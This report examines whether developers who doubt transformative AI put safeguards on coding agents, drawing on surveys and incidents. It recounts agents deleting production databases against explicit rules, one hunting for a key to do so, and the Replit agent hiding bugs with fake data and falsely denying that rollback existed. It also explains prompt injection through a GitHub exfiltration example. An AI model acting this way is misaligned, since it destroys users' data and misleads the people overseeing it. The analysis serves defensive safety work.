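# Whether developers who doubt transformative AI adopt safeguards for AI agents

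## The question and the safeguards it concerns

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and calls other services to finish a software task. A safeguard is any measure that limits or checks what an agent does, such as keeping it inside a restricted part of the computer, having it ask before acting, or reading the code it writes before anyone relies on it. Some people want safeguards because they expect AI to transform the world within a few decades. Many developers who use agents do not expect this, and the question is what would lead them to adopt safeguards anyway. Perhaps only the damage that agents already do can persuade them, or perhaps persuasion matters less than the tool's default settings.

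Suppose a developer thinks talk of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work) is hype, but finds a coding agent useful. The developer gives the agent a long task, switches off its requests for approval because they keep interrupting, and goes to dinner. The laptop holds credentials for the live system that customers use. If the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, it could do damage even if it isn't brilliant and has no plans of its own.

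In the blog post *Agentic coding techniques*, a developer calls the AI industry "a bubble built on hype and lies and debt", then explains how to get good work out of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer runs agents in isolation with narrow credentials and reviews their code before using it. One person is little evidence of what other developers do, but this example shows that someone can have contempt for the industry's promises and still take strict precautions with its tools.

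On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code to manage cloud servers through Terraform, a program that builds and removes infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file recording what already exists. Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this file was on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old file. The agent loaded the file, which described the real platform, and ran the command that destroys everything the file lists. This deleted the database, including two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it a day later. The agent had earlier advised keeping the infrastructure for his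 two projects separate, but Grigorev had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes the coder as saying he still finds AI assistants a great time saver and hopes others will adopt the safeguards he went without. Nothing in the story depends on what he thinks about AGI.

### Where each safeguard acts

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and checking the result. The agent repeats these steps until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, for instance, it runs the tests, reads the errors, searches the source files, edits them and runs the tests again. The language model only produces text, which a program called the harness turns into actions before feeding the results back to the model.

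In an ordinary local session, a coding agent can run any command its user could. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely do the opposite, taking on the user's files, credentials and network access and then treating text from strangers as harmless.

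A sandbox restores some of the limits by running an agent in an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials it can reach. The operating system often enforces these restrictions, so they don't depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that permission settings determine whether an action runs, while isolation determines what the action can reach once it does. Sandboxes differ in what they cover. The one built into Claude Code, for example, confines shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but not the agent's file-editing tools. If a sandbox has network access, anything the agent can read can still leak.

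Restricting credentials means giving the agent only the keys that its task needs. *Agentic coding techniques* describes an access token for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, that works only for chosen projects, so that a hijacked agent can't get at the others. OpenAI goes further for agents on its own servers. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available while the environment installs its software, and the system removes them before the agent starts. On a developer's own machine, OpenAI lets users make files of secrets unreadable to the agent. Restricting credentials matters even with a good sandbox, because an agent may be able to do damage outside it. An agent that can write to only one folder can still empty a live database if it has the database's key and a network connection. In Grigorev's case, a key without the right to delete the live system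 would have prevented the disaster.

A permission prompt is a request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it. It gives the user a last chance to stop a harmful action, but it works only if the user pays attention, and Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can also approve more than they realise, because an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, as Anthropic warns in its security documentation. Both Claude Code and Codex offer a bypass mode, which lets the agent act without permission prompts (Claude Code keeps a few exceptions). The sandbox, if there is one, then provides most of the machine's remaining protection from mistakes.

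In an automated action check, a second AI model decides in the user's place whether each action may run, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. The programmer Simon Willison objected in March 2026 that AI-based protections don't behave the same way every time, and said he trusts a sandbox with fixed rules much more. He has a point about predictability. But a sandbox can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one inside it, which a classifier is at least designed to do, so it seems wrong to treat them as substitutes.

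Logging prevents nothing by itself, but it helps people work out afterwards what happened. Grigorev, for example, could tell that the previous night's backup had existed because Amazon's event record listed it, even though the backup itself was no longer visible. Claude Code writes each message, action and result to a file on the user's machine, and Codex can send similar records to a company's monitoring system if someone turns that on.

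The last safeguard is code review. A review norm is a shared expectation that a person, or another checker, examines code before anyone merges or deploys it. Developers commonly propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared version of the program. OpenAI advises users to treat Codex's suggestions like any other pull request. Other safeguards can reinforce review; the classifier described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* by default stops an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. However, review covers the code an agent submits but not the commands it runs while working, and Grigorev's agent could act on the database without a pull request. Afterwards he extended review to commands. Agents no longer run Terraform for him, and he reads every plan and carries out every destructive step himself.

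### Transformative AI and the ways to doubt it

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and listed some developments that would probably qualify:

- AI that can do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that brings about such a change.
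- AI that can do the jobs which made up most full-time employment, or over half of all wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives a change of that size.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than AGI. A system that enormously sped up science but lacked many human abilities would be transformative without being AGI. Surveys more often ask about AGI, and Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. So a developer who dismisses AGI as hype may have no settled view on transformative AI.

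People who dismiss such forecasts do so for different reasons. Some think very powerful AI will never come, and others only that it won't come soon. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, which sorts objections to worrying about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), calls both groups "Fizzlers", with a separate label, "When-skeptics", for those who think it is very far away. Others accept that it may come but doubt that it would be dangerous. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists the objections that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic and that people can always turn it off. Here, "skeptic" means a person who uses AI agents but doubts that transformative AI will arrive in the next few decades. This includes people who think it will never arrive, but not those who expect it shortly and think it will be harmless.

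Developers' reasons for adopting safeguards depend on why they doubt transformative AI. A developer who thinks it is far off can agree that far more capable agents would need strict controls, but see no hurry. One who thinks it would be harmless may see little point in controls on future agents, even while expecting those agents within years. One who thinks the technology is brittle has, if anything, an extra reason to restrain it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that the evidence for a path to AGI is flimsy and that the greatest risk from AI is people's false faith in fragile systems. That view can easily support running agents in a sandbox.

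Doubt also comes in degrees. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that most people who doubt superintelligence will arrive still give it a very small chance, usually above zero. It argues that even a tiny probability, multiplied by an infinite stake, counts against the skeptics. That argument proves too much, because an infinite stake would outweigh every other concern as well. A version with finite stakes is more reasonable. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and treated that estimate as important to making AI risk a major priority. Someone who put the chance at 10% would think transformative AI unlikely in that period, but could still want precautions.

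### Good reasons, persuasive reasons and no reasons

Three questions about a safeguard are easy to confuse: which reasons for it are good, which reasons persuade people, and whether people need any reason to end up using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A reason can be either kind without being the other. The possibility that a future agent will hide its actions may be a good reason to protect its logs and yet persuade no skeptic. The story of Grigorev's database may persuade many people, but it would be a poor argument for reviewing pull requests, because such review would not have prevented what happened.

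A developer who installs Codex and keeps the default settings gets a sandbox because OpenAI chose to turn it on, whether or not the developer has thought about it. A high rate of use therefore doesn't show that developers found the arguments for a safeguard convincing. The popularity of an argument also doesn't establish that the safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

There are three competing views about how safeguards spread among skeptics. The first is that skeptics adopt them only for near-term reliability, because of failures today's agents already cause. The second is that people can follow the same practice for different reasons, so rules and defaults are what should change. The third is that present failures justify too few safeguards, so someone has to make the case about future AI.

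How much these views conflict in practice depends on the safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four causes of dangerous actions by agents. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may be misled by prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in content it reads that can turn it against its user. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. When auto mode was new, Anthropic said it did not see this last cause in practice, though it tests every model it releases for it. Blocking the action is a defence in all four cases, so skeptics and believers often want the same safeguards. The table gives a rough judgement of where they differ.

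| Safeguard | Payoff with today's agents | Payoff if agents become far more capable or pursue aims of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Obvious: confines a mistaken deletion | Large, if the agent can't get out |
| Restricted credentials | Obvious: a command without the right key fails | Large: limits what the agent could seize |
| Permission prompt | Obvious, if the user reads it | Depends on whether the user can judge the action |
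| Automated action check | Obvious: blocks deletions and leaks nobody asked for | Large, if the checker keeps up |
| Code review before merging | Obvious: catches bugs and security holes | Depends on whether the reviewer can spot deliberate flaws |
| Ordinary session log | Moderate: helps with diagnosis and repair | Larger, if the agent leaves it alone |
| Log that the agent cannot alter | Small for most users | Main payoff: the agent can't hide what it did |
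| Monitoring the agent's written reasoning | Some: can expose a misunderstanding | Main payoff: can reveal an aim behind harmless-looking actions |
| Testing models for goals of their own | Small for most users | Main payoff: can catch the problem before release |

Developers may also differ in how strong a safeguard they want. A skeptic who only wants to contain a program that makes mistakes may be content with a light sandbox that restricts a few commands. Someone who expects a capable opponent will want a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating-system core, and will put up with more trouble to get it. Two developers can therefore both say they sandbox their agents and still disagree about how much protection is enough.

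## What developers believe about advanced AI and how they run agents

Many developers doubt that AGI is close, though it is unclear from surveys how many. The evidence on how developers run their agents is better. Most say they keep some control over them, but a large minority don't. It is much harder to tell whether the doubters are more careful than other developers, because the figures on forecasts and the figures on safeguards come from different surveys.

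### Forecasts of AGI

The most direct question about developers' beliefs on advanced AI comes from Devographics, which surveys web developers every year. For a month in early 2025, Devographics (2025) invited web developers of all experience levels, including people who used no AI tools, to take a survey on AI. On the form for Devographics' *State of AI 2025* (2025), respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that "We will reach AGI ("real", thinking artificial intelligence) within the next 10 years" and that AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

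More than 4,000 people took part in the survey, which Sacha Greif runs. *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* (Greif, 2025) describes the results in words rather than numbers. Opinion on AGI was split, and many respondents pointed out that the term has no clear definition. Most were neutral on existential risk, with a slight lean towards optimism.

"Split" is vague, but Greif could hardly have used it unless a sizeable group disagreed. Most of that group must also have used AI to generate code, since 91% of respondents did and the other 9% are too few to account for the disagreement. So developers who used AI daily and thought AGI was far off were common, at least among web developers in early 2025.

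A developer can disagree with that statement without being a skeptic in the sense used here. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 would disagree because the statement allows only ten years, but still expects it within a few decades. Another developer might disagree because of the words "real, thinking", believing that no machine will ever truly think, and still expect software to do most paid work by 2040, which would count as transformative AI on Karnofsky's definition. Conversely, a skeptic could agree with the statement, expecting AGI soon but thinking it will change the economy only slowly. I can only guess which of these matters most, but it is probably the ten-year limit, in which case the share who disagreed overstates the share of skeptics.

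The middle of the scale is also hard to interpret, because a respondent who picks "neutral" might think the chances are even, might never have thought about it, or might find the question too muddled to answer. A better question would describe an outcome and ask for its probability, for example the chance that by 2045 AI can do most of today's jobs at about the cost of a human worker. That would also separate people who put the chance at zero from people who put it at 10%.

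The answers are also nearly two years old. *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that the average share of code that respondents produced with AI rose from 28% in the 2025 survey to 54% in the 2026 one. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes the survey's own summary, which puts the later figure at 56%. People whose work changed that much may have changed their forecasts too. Some will have been impressed, and others will have seen enough confident mistakes to become more doubtful.

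In the 2026 survey, 37% of respondents agreed that AI is in a bubble and 33% strongly agreed, according to *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of a web development podcast (Bos and Tolinski, 2026). A bubble is a claim about investment, so these figures don't measure how many developers are skeptical of AI itself. Investors overpaid for internet companies in the late 1990s, and the internet still changed the economy. Wes Bos, one of the podcast's hosts, is sure both that AI is in a bubble and that programming won't go back to what it was.

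Polls of AI companies' staff and panels of professional forecasters also cannot establish how many developers doubt transformative AI. People who work at an AI company have usually bet their careers on the technology, and forecasting panels recruit people for their knowledge or their record at prediction. Neither group is much like the developers who use coding agents for everyday work, such as maintaining a shop's website.

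### What developers worry about

Job loss ranked first among the general AI risks that concerned developers in the 2026 Devographics survey. Bos and Tolinski report that military use followed with 45% and environmental damage with 40%. Greif notes that the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news during the survey, which may have moved military use up the list.

Developers may fear losing their jobs to AI whether or not they expect transformative AI. A developer who expects AI to replace most programmers and most other office workers is predicting something close to transformative AI, even if they dismiss the term AGI. But as one respondent pointed out to Greif, losing your job to AI only requires your boss to think that AI can do it, so a developer who thinks the technology is overrated could also fear for their job.

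Questions about AI in programming bring out more practical worries. JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025), from a company that makes programming tools, lists the five that respondents named most:

- the uneven quality of AI-written code
- AI tools' limited grasp of complex code and logic
- risks to privacy and security
- possible harm to developers' own skills
- AI's lack of awareness of context

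All five concern tools that people already use. This gives some support for arguing from present failures, because developers already believe such failures matter. But it is weak evidence about their views on future AI, because people asked about AI in software development will naturally talk about software development. A respondent who privately fears losing control of advanced AI has little reason to mention it.

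These practical worries seem to be easing. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. Its *Agents on a leash* compares their answers with the site's 2025 annual survey. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%. Accuracy and security remained the two biggest concerns.

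Part of the fall may come from a change in who uses agents. Daily use at work rose from 14% to 37% of respondents between the two surveys, and Stack Overflow found that daily users worry a bit less. Suppose that 40% of daily users and 60% of everyone else strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier. The growth in daily use would then lower the overall figure from 57% to about 53%, even if nobody changed their mind. More than half of the fall would remain unexplained, even with this generous gap between the two groups. Likely reasons for the rest are that agents improved and that a short spring survey and a long annual one attract different people.

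If worry keeps falling as agents improve, arguments for safeguards that rely on present failures will become weaker. A developer who adopted a safeguard because agents make mistakes may drop it once mistakes become rare, even if the remaining ones are just as serious.

### Who answers these surveys

All of these surveys depend on volunteers. According to the Devographics summary, as quoted by beSpacific, a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it and care about it. That could make the estimate of skeptics too high or too low, since people who care about AI include both enthusiasts and people who are angry about it.

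The mix of respondents can change the order of a ranking even when nobody's opinion changes. WeAreDevelopers' *The State of WebDev AI 2025 Results* (2025) reports that 90% of that year's respondents were men. *The Hype Meets the Data* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that in the survey's 2026 edition, 58% of women and non-binary respondents were concerned about AI's ecological impact, against 37% of men. The overall figure of 40% is close to the men's because most respondents were men. If men had made up half of the sample, it would have been about 47%, which is higher than the 45% for military use. The two concerns could then have swapped second and third place, though the military figure might have moved as well.

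JetBrains does more than most to correct for this. For its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), the company recruited respondents through advertisements, social media, referrals and its own channels, then discarded suspicious responses, such as those completed too fast. It weighted the remaining responses to match its estimates of how many professional developers live in each region. It also adjusted for employment, programming languages and use of JetBrains products, and cut the share of its own users by another tenth because they were probably more willing to reply.

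This kind of weighting corrects only measured imbalances. If Brazilian developers who are excited about AI answer more often than other Brazilian developers with the same job and programming language, giving Brazilians the correct total weight leaves that imbalance in place. The results can't be weighted by excitement about AI because there is no reliable count of how many developers are excited about it.

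People also skip questions in long surveys or quit partway through. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses to a 103-question form, but its job satisfaction result is based on 18,876 answers. People who answer a given question may have stronger feelings about it than those who don't.

People are not very good at measuring their own work. JetBrains (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of their code from the previous month was written entirely by agents, with some AI help, and without AI. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%, which add up to 112%. Respondents picked a range for each kind of code, so some of the excess may come from turning ranges into averages. Either way, a difference of a few points between two such figures means very little.

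### How developers say they run agents

Agent use at work rose from 31% of respondents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59% in April 2026, less than a year later. Stack Overflow reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and that 60% block them from making unapproved system changes. Just over two thirds work with a single agent, and about a sixth run several that overlap or coordinate.

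The 60% presumably refers to people who use agents, since only 59% of all respondents use them at work. If so, about two in five agent users don't block unapproved changes, and more than a third let agents run on their own more than rarely. Even if the sample had been random, chance could have shifted these figures by three or four points, but a shift that small wouldn't change the overall result. Most agent users are cautious, but the minority who aren't is large enough to cause many accidents.

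What the cautious majority does is less clear. Developers who block unapproved changes may have deliberately set a rule that keeps agents away from live systems, or they may just have left the tool's default permission prompts on. A developer who approves nearly every prompt without reading it can also truthfully say they don't run agents on autopilot. Grigorev was directing his agent step by step when it destroyed his database, so he would probably have counted among the 63%.

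The reverse is also possible. A developer who lets an agent work alone all night inside a sealed virtual machine, with no passwords and no network, would count as running it on autopilot, yet the agent could do less damage than Grigorev's did. The questions about autopilot and approval measure how closely people supervise agents but not how much an agent could destroy if supervision failed, which depends on sandboxes and credentials.

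Individual developers also vary in caution from task to task. Bos described starting Claude Code in bypass mode for quick chores on his own computer, and called it one of his favourite ways of working. His co-host Scott Tolinski uses Claude Code inside his projects, but prefers a more permissive agent called Pi for deleting files from his home storage server, because he is tired of Claude Code asking for permission to read a file he has just told it to read. If a survey asked how often they let agents run freely, both would have to average over quite different habits. Surveys would be more informative if they asked what the agent could reach during the developer's last task, which actions needed approval, and who read the result.

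Bos and Tolinski made a similar complaint about the 2026 Devographics survey. They wanted to know whether developers watch their agents or start several and walk away, and how much of the agents' code anyone reads.

The 2025 edition gives a rough idea of how much AI-written code people changed before using it. Respondents reported that AI produced 28% of their code and that they reworked 61% of that portion. Reworked AI code therefore made up about 17% of all code, and AI code left unchanged made up about 11%. Greif mistakenly described the 17% as code that AI had written with no human refactoring. Both figures are approximate, because heavy users of AI may rework less of its code than light users do.

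Reworking code is also an imperfect sign of review, because someone can read a change carefully and find nothing to fix, or have a second agent tidy up code that no person has read. But the amount of code that needs checking has grown since then, as AI's share of web developers' code has roughly doubled. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 report on the state of code and describes checking as the new bottleneck. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it benefits if people believe this, but the growth in AI-written code makes the finding plausible.

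Engineers who build products out of AI models may be loosening their control over agents sooner than other developers. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on a yearly survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, Yaron (2026) describes teams giving agents write access, which lets the agents change things as well as view them. An agent with write access can still need approval for each change, so granting it isn't necessarily reckless, but it does make mistakes more harmful. Ordinary developers may adopt these teams' practices later.

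### Whether forecasts and safeguards go together

None of this establishes whether skeptics run agents differently from people who expect transformative AI. Devographics asked one group about AGI in 2025, and Stack Overflow asked a different group about supervision in 2026. Usage logs and settings files can show which safeguards people actually use, but not what those people expect from AI.

Separate percentages for developers' beliefs and their safeguards don't show how many skeptics use safeguards. If half of all agent users are skeptics and, as in the April survey, 60% block unapproved changes, then a group of 100 users has 50 skeptics and 60 blockers. At most 50 of the blockers can be non-skeptics, so at least 10 skeptics must block unapproved changes, and all 50 might. The share of skeptics who do so could be anything from 20% to 100%.

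Individual cases fit either story. *Agentic coding techniques* expresses contempt for the AI industry's promises and describes isolating every agent. Bos thinks AI is in a bubble and sometimes turns off every prompt, but he may not be a skeptic in the sense used here, since he also calls AI a monumental change for his industry.

A proper comparison requires the same people to answer both questions, with their answers sorted into a two-by-two table. The figures below are invented and represent 1,000 developers who use agents.

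| | Block unapproved changes | Don't block them | Share who block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt transformative AI in the next few decades | 340 | 160 | 68% |
| Expect it in the next few decades | 260 | 240 | 52% |

Skeptics' 16-point lead in blocking unapproved changes could arise because more of them are veterans, even if forecasts made no difference. For example, half of the 1,000 developers might be veterans and half newcomers, with 80% of veterans and 40% of newcomers blocking unapproved changes regardless of what they think about AI. If 350 of the veterans but only 150 of the newcomers were skeptics, the result would be exactly the table above.

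eido-askayo reports that respondents to the 2026 Devographics survey who relied more on AI tended to have fewer years of experience. Experience may well affect both how developers use agents and what they expect from AI, so a fair comparison would match developers who doubt transformative AI with other developers who have similar experience.

Comparisons also need to account for the employer. A bank may require every programmer to use a sandbox while a start-up lets each person choose, and the two may also attract people with different views of AI. Comparing colleagues within one company removes that problem but can hide a real effect. If a skeptical manager wrote the company's strict policy, everyone there would use the same safeguards, and the comparison would show no effect of skepticism even though it led to the policy. Asking who chose each safeguard would help, as would comparing people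 who do similar work, since a developer with access to customers' data has more reason to be careful than one building a personal website.

Such a study would need only about 370 people in each group to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 65%. Stack Overflow's April survey was nearly big enough, with 1,100 respondents, 59% of whom used agents. Separating veterans from newcomers and one employer from another would take several times as many people.

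Some of the data may already exist. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report 2025* (2025) advertises "predictions on AGI" among its findings, and anyone can download the anonymised answers. JetBrains showed each respondent only some of the 585 questions, partly at random. If half of the 24,534 respondents saw the question about AGI and an independent half saw one about checking AI-written code, about 6,100 people would have seen both. That would be more than enough for a first look, though a 2025 question about checking code is a poor measure of how people supervise agents now.

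Even if a gap remained after all these controls, developers' beliefs about AI might not be the cause. For example, an agent wiping a disk may lead a developer both to start taking backups and to conclude that AI is nowhere near replacing anyone. Surveying the same people twice would show whether their beliefs or their safeguards changed first.

The comparison would also not show why anyone adopted a safeguard. An experiment could separate the effect of persuasion from that of default settings by randomly assigning new users to read an account of a real accident, an argument about future AI, or neither, then checking their settings a month later.

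## The view that safeguards must be argued from present failures

A developer who thinks an AI takeover will never happen won't spend time guarding against one, but may well pay for backups because disks fail. People who want to argue for safeguards from present failures therefore expect such a developer to accept some extra work or expense to avoid a lost database, a leaked key or a broken build. An argument about future AI adds nothing for someone who rejects the forecast, and it may put them off.

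### Control without superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They accept that AI may be transformative in the long run, so they aren't quite skeptics in the sense used here. But they reject the usual idea of superintelligence, and they think engineers already have most of the tools for keeping AI under control.

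Many of these tools, such as least privilege, fail-safes and circuit breakers, come from older fields. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, so it might halt an agent that deletes more than ten files in a minute. Designers can also make actions reversible. All of these are useful against an agent that simply makes mistakes.

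Narayanan and Kapoor are much less keen on having a person approve every action. They argue that this loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving requests without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts fits the first prediction, though the rate would also be high if nearly all the requests were fine.

They call their general approach resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They recommend that governments adopt "no regret" policies, which help however AI turns out. A developer's nearest equivalent is a backup, which is worth having whether data is lost to an agent, a colleague's mistake or a fire.

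Narayanan and Kapoor object to arguing from catastrophe partly because they think its probability can't be estimated reliably. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe, they argue, offers neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, which is why estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, a developer can reasonably dismiss someone's 10% estimate of catastrophe, though failures such as deleted databases do leave a record.

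They also expect market forces to create most of the pressure for safeguards, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be commercially viable. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that market forces worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm back to the product. The owner of a deleted database soon notices and can usually find the cause, as with a car crash, but a leaked key can be more like social media because the developer may never learn which session leaked it. The market argument is therefore more convincing for deletions than for leaks, and weaker still when other people bear the losses.

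### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's argument for isolating agents also doesn't depend on forecasts. A language model receives the user's request and everything it reads along the way as one sequence of text, so it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. If a web page includes an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the agent may do it. Willison named this attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname.

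Simon Willison complains that developers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its own rules and, for example, provide a recipe for napalm. Developers who make this mistake ignore prompt injection because they think it is an embarrassment for the AI company rather than a problem for them. Pointing out that the attacker wants their access keys probably helps to get their attention.

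Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate outward

One tool that connected agents to GitHub let them read private data, read text written by strangers, and publish data. An attacker could post a public bug report with instructions hidden in it. An agent that read the report could then look through the user's private projects and publish what it found in a pull request. Removing any one of the three capabilities would stop the attack.

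Willison distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but that may not help the defender, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on other people.

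Isolation limits what a fooled agent can reach, however cleverly the attacker words the instructions, but it doesn't make the model any harder to fool. A coding agent usually needs some network access to download software, so developers allow a short list of sites. If GitHub is on the list, the agent can still leak data through it, as in the attack above. Keeping secrets away from the agent is often easier than blocking every way it could leak them.

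The trifecta covers only theft. An agent with no network connection can still delete every file in its folder, whether or not an attacker prompts it, and deletion seems to be the more common harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents. Researchers staged 89 of the incidents as demonstrations against products on the market, and 72 caused harm in actual use. Among those 72, data loss was the main harm in 32 and disclosure in 10.

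*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, also separates real harm from demonstrations. It counts a famous attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a crafted email could make the assistant leak data, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. These counts probably understate thefts, since some surely go unnoticed. Still, a skeptic who asks for actual victims will find more from deletions than from thefts.

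### Three deletions

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for companies that sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he tried building an app on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype he had built in a few hours. By the 17th he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and then the agent deleted his database.

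Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. According to SaaStr's own account, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After a database query came back empty, the agent ran commands anyway that wiped records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had assumed the test version of his app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version.

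The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Replit had a rollback feature that returned a project to an earlier state, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that it had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature. Fortune (2025) and others repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". Its false answer about rollback is a good reason to distrust that explanation, and a language model can write a plausible confession without information about what caused its actions.

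Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically. Replit now stops the agent from modifying the live database and lets it read only a copy. That separation would have prevented the loss. Rollback repaired it afterwards, but the eleven warnings had no effect. A sandbox around the whole project wouldn't have helped either, because the live database would have been inside it.

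Lemkin said afterwards that AI safety felt "more visceral" to him and that he was a little worried about it. Those who argue for safeguards from present failures would expect this kind of change of mind, although his views on transformative AI aren't known.

The second deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026). He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

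The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds and removed the backups too, since Railway stored them on the same volume. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. The next morning, people turned up to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

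Crane wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a key, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a key limited to the test environment would have stopped the deletion, as would a sandbox that kept the agent from reading the file where it found the key.

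An agent deleted a production database, and a delay would have made the deletion easy to undo. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion commands from programs took effect at once. Railway (2026) cited the incident as its reason for extending the 48 hours to programs.

Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited this kind of action. Crane concludes that written rules are only advice to a model, and that the keys and services themselves have to enforce the limits. Lemkin's eleven warnings support the same conclusion.

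The third deletion, Grigorev's, happened in February 2026. Either a more limited key or separate infrastructure for his two projects would have prevented it. He has since added deletion protection, independent backups, and a program that restores the latest backup into a new database every night and checks that it works.

These cases suggest that an accident persuades its victim, but they are weaker evidence about whether it persuades anyone else. The press widely covered the deletion of Lemkin's database, yet seven months later Grigorev gave an agent control of his live system. Two months after that, the PocketOS agent found its key. The stories may still have done a lot of good, since nobody can count the developers who read about Lemkin and took away their agent's access.

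### What a safeguard is worth

The argument from present failures comes down to a comparison of costs. Let p be the chance that an agent takes a certain harmful action in a given year, L the loss if it does, and e the share of that loss that a safeguard prevents. Without the safeguard, the developer should expect to lose p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − e), but the developer also pays the safeguard's cost, c. The safeguard pays for itself when

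c + p × L × (1 − e) < p × L

which simplifies to

c < p × L × e

Grigorev combined his two projects, which he could have kept apart for at most about $120 a year. Suppose that losing the course platform's data would have cost him $10,000 and that separation would have prevented the loss. Separation was then worth paying for if the chance of such an accident was above 1.2% a year.

The following figures are invented. They describe a developer who runs a small business and whose time is worth $100 an hour. A sandbox takes eight hours a year to set up and maintain. Reading every line the agent writes takes half an hour on each of 220 working days.

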